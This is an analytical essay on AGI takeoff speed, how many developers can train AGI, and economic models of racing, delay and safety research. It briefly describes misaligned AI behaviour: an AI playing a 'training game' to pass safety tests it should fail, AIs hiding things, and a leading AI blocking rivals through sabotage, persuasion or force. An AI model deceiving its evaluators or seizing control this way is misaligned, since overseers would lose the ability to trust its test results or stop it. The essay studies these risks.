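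His correction complicates the argument that a slower takeoff leaves more groups able to train AGI, because a fast takeoff also helps followers. If followers depend mostly on public ideas, and those ideas arrive ten times faster, they catch up in a tenth of the time. Relative to the length of the takeoff, they may therefore be no further behind than in a slow one.

But followers also have to raise money, build data centres and hire people, which faster research doesn't speed up as much. Some of them will try to steal what they can't develop. Kokotajlo suggested that spies and leaks would do less to spread technology in a takeoff than they did in the Industrial Revolution, because spies then had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. During a takeoff, a company might need to keep its secrets for only a few years or months. A longer takeoff gives others more chances to steal them.

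A developer can also publish a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model. Pilz and colleagues warn that this spreads the model's abilities immediately and irreversibly. A group unable to build an AGI itself could download an open-weight one and train it further, and might give it power-seeking goals.

The takeoff might also be slow because extra computing power stops helping much, in which case the leader's larger budget would buy only a small lead. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects these diminishing returns to let "meek" models, trained with modest resources, approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues describe an extreme case in which performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits were more than 99 percent accurate by the early 2000s, so a developer with far more money had almost nothing left to gain. If AI abilities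 in general leveled off like this a little above the human level, the takeoff would be slow and the followers would close most of the gap.

### What else slows down

In the example, the followers gain so much over 69 months because the slowdown affects only the leader. The cost of matching the first AGI keeps falling threefold a year as chips and training methods improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years. If chips lower the cost at that rate, better training methods must account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 a year. The table shows what happens over 69 months if the slowdown also affects chips or methods.

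| What slows down | Fall in the cost of matching the first AGI | Cost after 69 months |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | About 550-fold | 18 million dollars |
| The leader, while chips stop improving | About 75-fold | 130 million dollars |
| The leader, while followers get no new methods | About 7-fold | 1.4 billion dollars |
| The leader, chips and methods, all in the same proportion | About 5-fold | 1.9 billion dollars |

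If the leader's progress and improvements in chips and methods all slow in the same proportion, the cost of training AGI falls no further than it does in the 18-month takeoff. Followers still have four extra years to raise money and build data centres.

It would be hard to stop new methods from reaching followers. A leading company can stop publishing its research, but this makes little difference if most useful ideas come from elsewhere, as in Kokotajlo's example. Universities and other companies would also have to stop, giving up the benefits of publishing to keep their research from people they may never have heard of.

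Governments have more control over chips. They can limit how many a group may buy, which works even if each chip gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to high-end chips, but it still trained DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier when it came out, in about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Better methods had made up for some of the missing hardware. Chip limits therefore have to get stricter as methods improve, or they will keep out fewer groups.

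### Counting the groups at different times

One could count the groups able to train AGI when the first group trains it, those that become able to later, or those that become able to before anyone can stop them.

When a small team finds a decisive insight, only that team can train AGI at first. With gradual progress, only rich incumbents have a realistic chance, but several of them may succeed within months of one another. Christiano's argument therefore makes it easier to predict which groups will be able to train AGI when the first one can, but it doesn't show that there will be fewer of them. The length of the takeoff doesn't directly affect how many groups can train AGI at that point, because the takeoff is only beginning. The number depends more on how far the other developers are behind the first.

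More groups will become able to train AGI over time as long as the cost keeps falling and nobody stops them. Slower progress in chips and training methods only delays these groups.

The risk of a misaligned AGI depends most on how many groups train AGI before anyone can stop them. The leader's own AI could stop latecomers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion that puts the first project to build AGI in a position to determine what happens next. That project could block other developers through sabotage, persuasion or force, or it could publish its models and give everyone access. Its chance of gaining this position depends on how fast, large and concentrated the explosion is. But even an aligned AI might let other people train dangerous systems if its developers built it to respect human independence and scientific curiosity.

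Governments could also stop latecomers, possibly long before any AI could. Suppose one group trains AGI at the start of the takeoff and a new group does so every six months after that. In an 18-month takeoff, three groups train AGI before the leader's AI is powerful enough to stop the rest. In a 69-month takeoff, twelve groups do. But if governments use the extra time to reach an agreement to stop latecomers, and it takes effect after ten months, only two groups train AGI.

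If each group's risk is 10 percent in the fast takeoff and 5 percent in the slow one, and their results are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned AGI is 27 percent in the fast takeoff. In the slow takeoff it is 46 percent without the agreement and 10 percent with it. The agreement could come later and still make the slow takeoff less risky than the fast one, but it would have to take effect within three years, before the seventh group trains its AGI.

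This example assumes that the agreement works and that the leader's AI is able and willing to stop latecomers after 18 months. If the leader's AI is misaligned, a fast takeoff may leave nobody able to stop it.

### Whether fewer is better

The usual argument for having few groups is that one group's failure is enough to produce a misaligned AGI. Even if the leading developers correctly judge that they couldn't control a model and decide not to deploy it, the cost of training such a model still falls, which Pilz and colleagues think greatly increases the risk that someone eventually trains one. Yudkowsky similarly expects that if one developer sees warning signs, such as its AI hiding things, and backs off to try to align it, another will go ahead.

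Having more groups also makes the methods for training AGI easier to steal or leak. A thief can target the company with the worst security, and every new project employs more people who might leak them.

But the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ assumes that one misaligned AGI causes a disaster no matter how many aligned ones exist. If the aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, a disaster happens only when every group fails, which has probability $p^n$. If each group has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent with three independent groups, compared with 10 percent with a single group. So whether more groups make the world safer depends largely on whether aligned AI can contain misaligned AI. The groups' failures also have to be fairly independent, because a flaw they all share would leave no aligned system to contain the misaligned ones.

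Pilz and colleagues see some hope for this kind of defence, since the leaders will have better models and enough hardware to run many more copies of them. But some kinds of attack may be easier than defence. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. A defending AI would also have a harder job in a slow takeoff than if it had arrived far ahead of the rest and had only people to deal with. It would have to keep up with misaligned systems while staying safe, and may lose if staying safe limits its abilities too much.

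Having few groups able to train AGI carries a risk even if nobody trains a misaligned one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned AGI does what its controllers want, which could include taking control of everyone else. They think it plausible that no human deserves to be trusted with that much power. Spreading AGI more widely would make it harder for one group to dominate, but would also mean more people could misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that measures to reduce racing between developers would lower both misuse and misalignment risk, so people can support those measures without agreeing on how many developers there should be.

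*AI centralization and the One Ring* gives a deliberately one-sided account of the worry about a single dominant project. But it grants that a single project may be the best available option, because high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many groups developing AI.

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, weigh the arguments for and against merging Western AGI development into one project. A single project would be easier to protect from theft, and Western companies would stop racing one another. The effect on the race between the United States and China is less clear, because a larger American lead might make the race less intense or might push China to speed up. In the full essay, published by Forethought, they call the overall balance very unclear, but their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because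 it would concentrate power.

That guess depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many people's estimates, and they haven't modelled how it compares with the risk from concentrated power. The owners of an AGI can abuse their power only if they control the AGI, so someone who thinks the owners probably won't control it has much more reason to want a single project, provided that it would be more careful than the several it replaced.

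Another proposal, which came up in the discussion of the essay, would allow only one Western project to carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a model. The project would do nothing else and would be closely supervised. Private companies would compete to develop and sell products based on its models, so the project could not charge monopoly prices or use its AI to lobby governments. This would leave only one Western group able to train AGI from scratch, without giving that group control over how everyone uses it. But someone would have to ensure that the project didn't secretly use its own models, and the person who made the proposal wasn't certain that anyone could.

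## Models of a single developer: when delay lowers the risk

Whether extra developers cancel out the benefit of a slower takeoff depends on how large that benefit is for each developer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this benefit by modeling a single developer with no rivals, using the same 18-month takeoff as Gan's work on competing companies. Gan's papers are preprints, and their results are scenarios based on assumed inputs, not estimates of the real risk. In particular, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

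### How the takeoff model works

The developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. It grows at the speed

$$F' = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

where $K$ is the developer's total computing power, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is how productive that research is with an AI of capability $F$ to help. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. Research still ends up 28 times as fast as it began, because $K$ grows eightfold in 18 months and the final AI makes research ten times as productive as the first one did.

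Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$, which grows by 0.086 a month when the research gets its usual 5 percent of the developer's computing power. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as what developers learn by studying models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, $S$ would grow only 2.7 times as fast.

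The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard is the rate per month at which it happens if it hasn't happened yet. Gan divides this hazard in two, following a distinction that Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates it with asteroid strikes, a state risk that builds up for as long as people remain exposed, and the creation of the first superintelligence, a step risk that comes with a single event. In Gan's model, state hazard comes from having an AI of a given capability in use, so it accrues every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, so it accrues with each gain in capability. The total is

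$$\text{hazard} = [h(F) + k(F)F']\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state hazard per month and $k(F)$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Each increase of about 0.69 in safety knowledge, $S$, halves both hazards.

Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an $H$ of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That probability corresponds to an $H$ of 1.39. Gan also assumes that half of this is state hazard, and that three quarters of it arises in the upper half of the capability range, which the developer crosses in the last three months.

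Step hazard comes from training, so it is more relevant than state hazard to the claim that a slower takeoff makes power-seeking goals less likely. State hazard depends more on what an AI does once people are using it, and on whether they can stop it.

### What a month of delay is worth

A slower developer knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay reduces $H$. For a short pause, after which the developer continues exactly as it would have done, the value is

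$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained per month, $A$ is the hazard still to come, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of the AI that the developer has while it waits.

At the start of the takeoff, $v$ is $0.086 \times 1.39 - 0.002$, or about 0.117. A one-month pause then would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The value of $v$ later falls, and it becomes negative after 15.9 months because the AI the developer already has is by then dangerous itself. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause delays the change to negative only until month 16.7. In this model, a developer that doesn't pause until the danger is clear has probably waited too long.

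A year at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to $S$, which multiplies all later hazard by $e^{-1.03}$, or about 0.36. A year's pause at the start would therefore reduce the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49 and add about 0.02 of hazard during the pause. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 40 percent.

But this drop is an input to the model rather than a finding. The AI Futures Project judged that strict regulation would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that the regulation would work like a year's pause with no growth in computing power, and chose the 0.086 to match that estimate. The model is more useful for working out what the same assumption implies for other ways of slowing down.

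Suppose the developer halves the share of computing power it gives to capability research. At any given capability and date, research then runs at about 71 percent of its former speed. The takeoff would last 1.41 times as long if computing power stayed constant, but because computing power keeps growing, it lasts only 22.1 months. Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe falls to 66 percent. Cutting the share from 50 to 7.7 percent stretches the takeoff to 30 months and lowers the probability to 47 percent.

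In both of these cases, the computing power taken from capability research goes to customers, so safety research gets more time but not a larger share of the computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 51 percent without any delay.

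| What the developer does | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Moves computing power from customers to safety research | 18 months | 51 percent |
| Halves capability research and gives the rest to customers | 22.1 months | 66 percent |
| Cuts capability research to 7.7 percent and keeps safety research at 5 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
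| Cuts capability research to 7.7 percent and raises safety research to 25 percent | 30 months | 16 percent |

A year of delay and a larger safety budget each reduce the risk by a similar amount here, and they work far better together. So the length of a takeoff is a poor guide to its risk unless one also knows how much safety research developers do during it.

### If safety research removes no danger

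If safety research teaches developers nothing useful, $S$ stays at zero and the hazard over the whole takeoff is

$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{F'}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

The state hazard, the part with $h(F)$, grows as $F'$ gets smaller, because the developer spends longer at each level. The step hazard, the part with $k(F)$, is the same at any speed. A permanently smaller share for capability research therefore raises the risk. In Gan's calibration, the value of a month without safety learning is negative whatever share the developer chooses.

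In the 30-month takeoff with 25 percent safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 16 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If safety research achieves nothing, the probability is about 80 percent, which is 5 points higher than at full speed.

Slowing down late is worse still. One proposal would have developers do their research with older AI models. In Gan's scenario they use models from 21 months earlier, and the restriction slows progress most when capability is rising fastest. If safety research achieves nothing, the restriction raises the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, because the developer spends the extra time with its most dangerous AI.

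The one exception is a year's pause at the very start, which lowers the probability by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything from it. The early AI is not very dangerous, so waiting adds only about 0.03 to $H$. Meanwhile the developer's computing power quadruples, so it later gets through the dangerous stages faster, which reduces $H$ by about 0.2. The pause helps only if it begins before about month 13.

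This exception depends on the assumption that hurrying is not dangerous in itself. If large steps are disproportionately risky, the burst of progress after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented. A steady slowdown could also make training safer even without new safety knowledge.

### Learning first and developing afterwards

Some proposals for regulating AI would cap the monthly hazard. A regulator might also promise that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. Gan asks when a regulator could guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research will be.

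In the scenario the ceiling is about 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a state hazard 57 times as high. The developer must therefore build up $S$ to at least $\ln 57$, or 4.05. With all its computing power in safety research it could add at most 0.236 a month, which would take 17.2 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the year of delay. If $a$ is the productivity of safety research as a fraction of the rate Gan assumes, both promises require

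$$a \ge \frac{4.05}{0.236 \times 30} \approx 0.57$$

If safety research turns out to be any less productive than this, no policy can keep both promises.

This bound is generous, because a developer that spent all its computing power on safety would never finish the takeoff. In Gan's practical plan, learn-then-replay, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and holds capability constant. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety research. Every level of capability arrives exactly one year late.

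The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for the scenario at full speed. At the assumed productivity, it leaves 2 percent. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists.

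This leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the developer could learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving customers during the replay. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of that value, but the risk would be 8 percent instead of 2.

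The plan also assumes that what developers learn from the first AI will remain useful for much stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether it will. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete during the takeoff, learn-then-replay fails at the rate of safety progress Gan assumes, because it needs safety research to be 1.07 times as productive. The probability of catastrophe would still fall a great deal. A simpler plan, in which the developer moves its capability research into safety for a year and then returns to its usual safety share, lowers the probability by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over and by 44 if half of it does.

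In Gan's scenario, waiting to do the safety research with the help of stronger AI isn't justified even if the research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, because everything before the pause would go unprotected. If half the knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to begin the pause is just after month 9, but waiting until then lowers the final risk by only about 3 points.

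A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also leave the total risk high. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A developer that only slows down when it hits the ceiling may spend years there. In one version of the scenario, safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed but the full-speed risk is still 75 percent. The ceiling then delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 percentage points.

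### When waiting costs lives

Gan counts only the danger from AI, but people also die of other causes while superintelligence is delayed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent.

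A developer that can choose when to launch faces a different problem. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger that builds up before superintelligence against the danger of launching it. If people face a constant hazard $b$ while they wait, and a launch at time $t$ succeeds with probability $q(t)$, the chance of getting through both is $e^{-bt}q(t)$. This is highest when

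$$\frac{q'(t)}{q(t)} = b$$

so waiting is worthwhile only while safety work raises the chance of success, in proportion, faster than the background hazard eats into it. With 40 years left to live, $b$ is about 2.5 percent a year. If a launch today had an 80 percent chance of success, waiting another year would make sense only if it raised that chance to more than about 82 percent.

Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes small enough to accept, and if it is slow, waiting achieves little. Similarly, in Gan's model, the value of a month's delay first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. It falls because the research has already removed much of the danger that another month could have prevented.

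In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He expects a very productive period of weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Gan's learn-then-replay, this plan puts the delay near the beginning of the takeoff, when developers have a useful AI to study and most of the danger is still to come.

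Bostrom adds safety tests, so that the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time, which is a reasonable way to model honest mistakes. But an AI that plays Cotra's training game would pass much more often than its real risk warranted, so the developer would launch early in the cases where waiting mattered most.

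Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk for as long as it continues, so none of this is evidence that delay fails to make AI safer. He asks how much of that reduction is worth the deaths that occur during the delay, and considers only the interests of people alive today. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had left the question of how to minimise existential risk for future work, and recommended not fixating on the specific numbers.

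### When faster progress is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) offers a more direct challenge, pointing out that earlier economic models usually treated stagnation as perfectly safe. But if a dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. Further progress may produce technical solutions, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The rate of technological growth that minimises risk is therefore usually above zero, and may well be high.

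They use the same two kinds of hazard as Gan. Faster growth reduces state risk because people spend less time at each level of technology. Its effect on the risk of moving to a new level, which they call transition risk, is less clear, and *Strategy* (2026), an essay on the paper, quotes a passage about this. Stopping for good can reduce transition risk, because some dangerous experiments then never happen. Speeding up leaves it unchanged if the same experiments happen sooner with no other change. But if doing experiments twice as fast more than doubles the hazard at any moment, faster growth raises transition risk. The best growth rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

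In a version from the previous year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) made a stronger case for speed. They argued that accelerating technology typically increases overall risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds enough danger. However, they were writing about an acceleration that affects every sector alike, so protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones.

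This largely explains why their conclusion differs from Gan's. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month however slowly capability advances, so a slower developer has more of it at each capability level. If safety research instead slowed in the same proportion as capability research, the developer would reach each level with the same knowledge as at full speed, and the delay would only add months of exposure.

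Which assumption fits better may depend on why the takeoff is slow. A developer that deliberately holds back capability research can keep its safety researchers working and give them some of the freed computing power. If the takeoff is slow because AI research is difficult, safety research may run into some of the same difficulties, especially if it depends on help from better AI. Researchers would still have more time to study existing models, but they might learn less per month than during a deliberate slowdown.

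## Models of several developers: how their number and their pace affect each other

The pace of a takeoff affects how many groups can train AGI, and the number of groups also affects the pace, because a group that slows down risks losing to a rival. If a slower takeoff lets more groups train AGI, the added competition could speed it up again.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has an ability $c$, which varies at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the others. A team with $e=1$ considers a rival's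 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If each team chooses the safety level that suits it best given what the others choose, they all settle on

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams therefore means less safety. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger costs the team less if it would probably have lost anyway, and with more rivals it probably would have.

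The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to an enmity of 0.5. When $\mu$ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as being the most able instead of the least. When $\mu$ is 5, ability matters five times as much.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu = 1$ | Five teams, $\mu = 1$ | Two teams, $\mu = 5$ | Five teams, $\mu = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0 percent | 60 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
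| Only its own ability | 56 percent | 72 percent | 3 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Everyone's ability | 42 percent | 67 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it lowers the risk when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Once each team knows its own, learning its rivals' as well can raise or lower the risk. It raises the risk when $\mu$ is 5, because a leader that sees a close second gives up safety to stay ahead, and lowers it when $\mu$ is 1, because a leader that sees a large gap can be more careful.

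In this model, teams choose how careful to be, and the race ends when one of them builds the first AI. Because the model stops there and does not represent time, it shows how competition might produce a badly trained AGI but not how long a takeoff would last.

### Why competing companies go faster

Gan puts several companies into the 18-month takeoff model and has each choose a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a large commercial prize. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company that arrives a year before two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

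Competing companies go faster than they would choose to as a group, for two reasons. Each company considers its own losses from a catastrophe but not its rivals'. Each also speeds up to win the prize for itself, which gains the industry as a whole nothing because some company wins the prize at any speed.

Gan measures both by asking how much a month of delay must reduce $H$, the total hazard over the takeoff, before a company accepts it. For $N$ competing companies the answer is

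$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of what all the companies stand to gain. With three companies this is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Companies that decided together would accept the delay for $r$ alone, which is 0.25 percent. With two competing companies the figure is 5.0 percent, and with four it is 10.6 percent.

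| Who sets the pace | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing companies | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| Three competing companies | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four or five competing companies | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |
| A common rule for three companies | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

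The three-company row is an input, because Gan chose the value of $\kappa$ that makes three companies pick the pace in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The rows for other numbers of competing companies depend on that choice. The common-rule row doesn't depend on $\kappa$, because a shared pace gives nobody a head start. If a head start mattered half as much, three companies would take 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If Gan instead starts from a 25 percent risk at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so competition accounts for a smaller but still large part of the danger.

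The companies' two reasons for moving fast reinforce each other. If the companies did not compete for the prize, they would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed but counted all the danger from their own research, the risk would be 33 percent.

The table also assumes that, at a given pace, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many companies it contains. That makes each of four companies less dangerous than each of two, which is hard to believe if each trains its own AGI. When Gan instead gives every company a fixed hazard of its own, adding companies doesn't always speed up the race. With the same prize, the reduction in $H$ that a company demands for a month's delay is highest with three companies, at 8.3 percent, and falls to about 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Beyond three, the companies may slow down a little as others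 join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, so a takeoff with more companies can be both slower and more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their model gives the industry a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's each new company brings its own computing power. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. They also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

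Limiting chips to slow a takeoff could delay AGI but make it more dangerous if few firms are developing it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, more resources may make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed.

### When only one company slows down

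In Gan's model, one company that alone slows to the pace of the common rule achieves only 27 percent of what the rule would. Its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas the rule would lower it to 6 percent. The two rivals still compete with each other, and either can cause a catastrophe that ruins all three companies.

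A smaller sacrifice reduces the risk roughly in proportion. If one company cuts its research share to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent. If all three companies cut their shares to 10 percent, the risk would be 52 percent. A promise to do so would not be enough, because each company would gain by breaking it while the others kept it.

In the more hopeful University of Chicago account, rivals respond to a firm's credible commitment to safety by slowing down themselves, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ times the business that each of the $N$ companies keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With three companies the threshold is three times, which is exactly the value Gan assumes. A company thinking of setting an example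 would therefore need to know a good deal about how much its rivals value the prize.

Requiring more safety work also achieves less without a limit on speed. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, competing companies would raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power from customers. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit.

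### If every company published its findings

In Gan's model, companies would also slow down if each of them published every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and none would have a reason to hurry for the prize. Each company's research would also make AGI arrive sooner and increase the danger for all of them equally. Each company would therefore weigh the danger against the benefit of an earlier arrival as the industry as a whole would, and the average research share would fall to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

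This result is surprising because people usually expect openness to speed up research. It depends on companies publishing all their research immediately. A company that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, which brings back some of the competition. A company can also get ahead by keeping some research private. Gan's model leaves out the help that publication gives foreign rivals.

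The last of these limits matters a lot for the number of groups able to train AGI. Gan's result covers only a fixed set of companies that all publish, but publication would remove the secrets that keep followers behind. A newcomer could use the published methods while keeping its own secret, and its lead would give the companies that had slowed down a reason to race again.

### When mutual restraint can last

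In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and never react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they improve their AIs at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate $g$, measured as a fraction of a firm's maximum speed. There is no danger while the better AI is below the threshold, and the danger grows as that AI moves further above it. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's AI improves.

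What happens depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average danger of racing ahead from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing |
| Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$ | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, while permanent racing breaks down |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do. In one example, the leader gains by going slowly until its rival catches up, provided the rival would then pace as well. If the rival would race regardless, the leader earns slightly less by slowing down than by racing from the start (0.340 against 0.345 for each unit of its current profit), so it races too. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain, but the firms can still end up racing even when safety improves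 almost as fast as AI can advance.

In this model, the leader stops at or near the threshold while the follower keeps racing, and both go slowly only once the follower has caught up. If AI is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting would cost it too much profit and expose it to too much danger. Pacing therefore has to start early, and it requires the leader to give up its advantage.

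Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models hidden until release. If safety improves at half of top speed and a model stays hidden for six months, a cheating firm can build a lead equal to three months of top-speed development before its rival notices. Longer delays make pacing harder to sustain when risk is in the middle range. When risk is high enough, firms can sustain pacing despite any delay, while at low risk no amount of openness makes pacing sustainable.

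This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing. But the teams in their model choose only once, and can use what they learn only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when another firm cheats, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. Openness seems more likely to help developers that already have some way of holding each other to a slower pace.

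Whether greater danger restrains a side also depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of the risk has no effect on the decision to race. The model assumes that losing means certain doom, so racing is better even if the winner has only a slim chance of surviving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can still make a profit, so it has something to protect.

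Carlsmith gives an example in which both sides can reasonably hold back. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if one side races alone, 60 percent if both race and 10 percent if neither does. Suppose a side values extinction at 0, winning outright at 100, sharing the future at 70 and living under the winner at 20. Its expected values are then:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
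|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 63 | 10 |
| It races | 50 | 28 |

Each side does better to race if the other races, but to hold back if the other holds back, because racing would then gain it more power but lose too much safety. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. With these values, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 58 percent likely to do the same.

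In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and a promise to hold back would be worth little without enforcement. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this description of the AI race, which people often give when they argue that someone else will build AGI if they don't. In Carlsmith's example, mutual restraint is stable as long as each side values sharing the future at more than five ninths of the value of winning it. A government that sees a shared future as little better than defeat is in a prisoner's dilemma even at the example's levels of risk.

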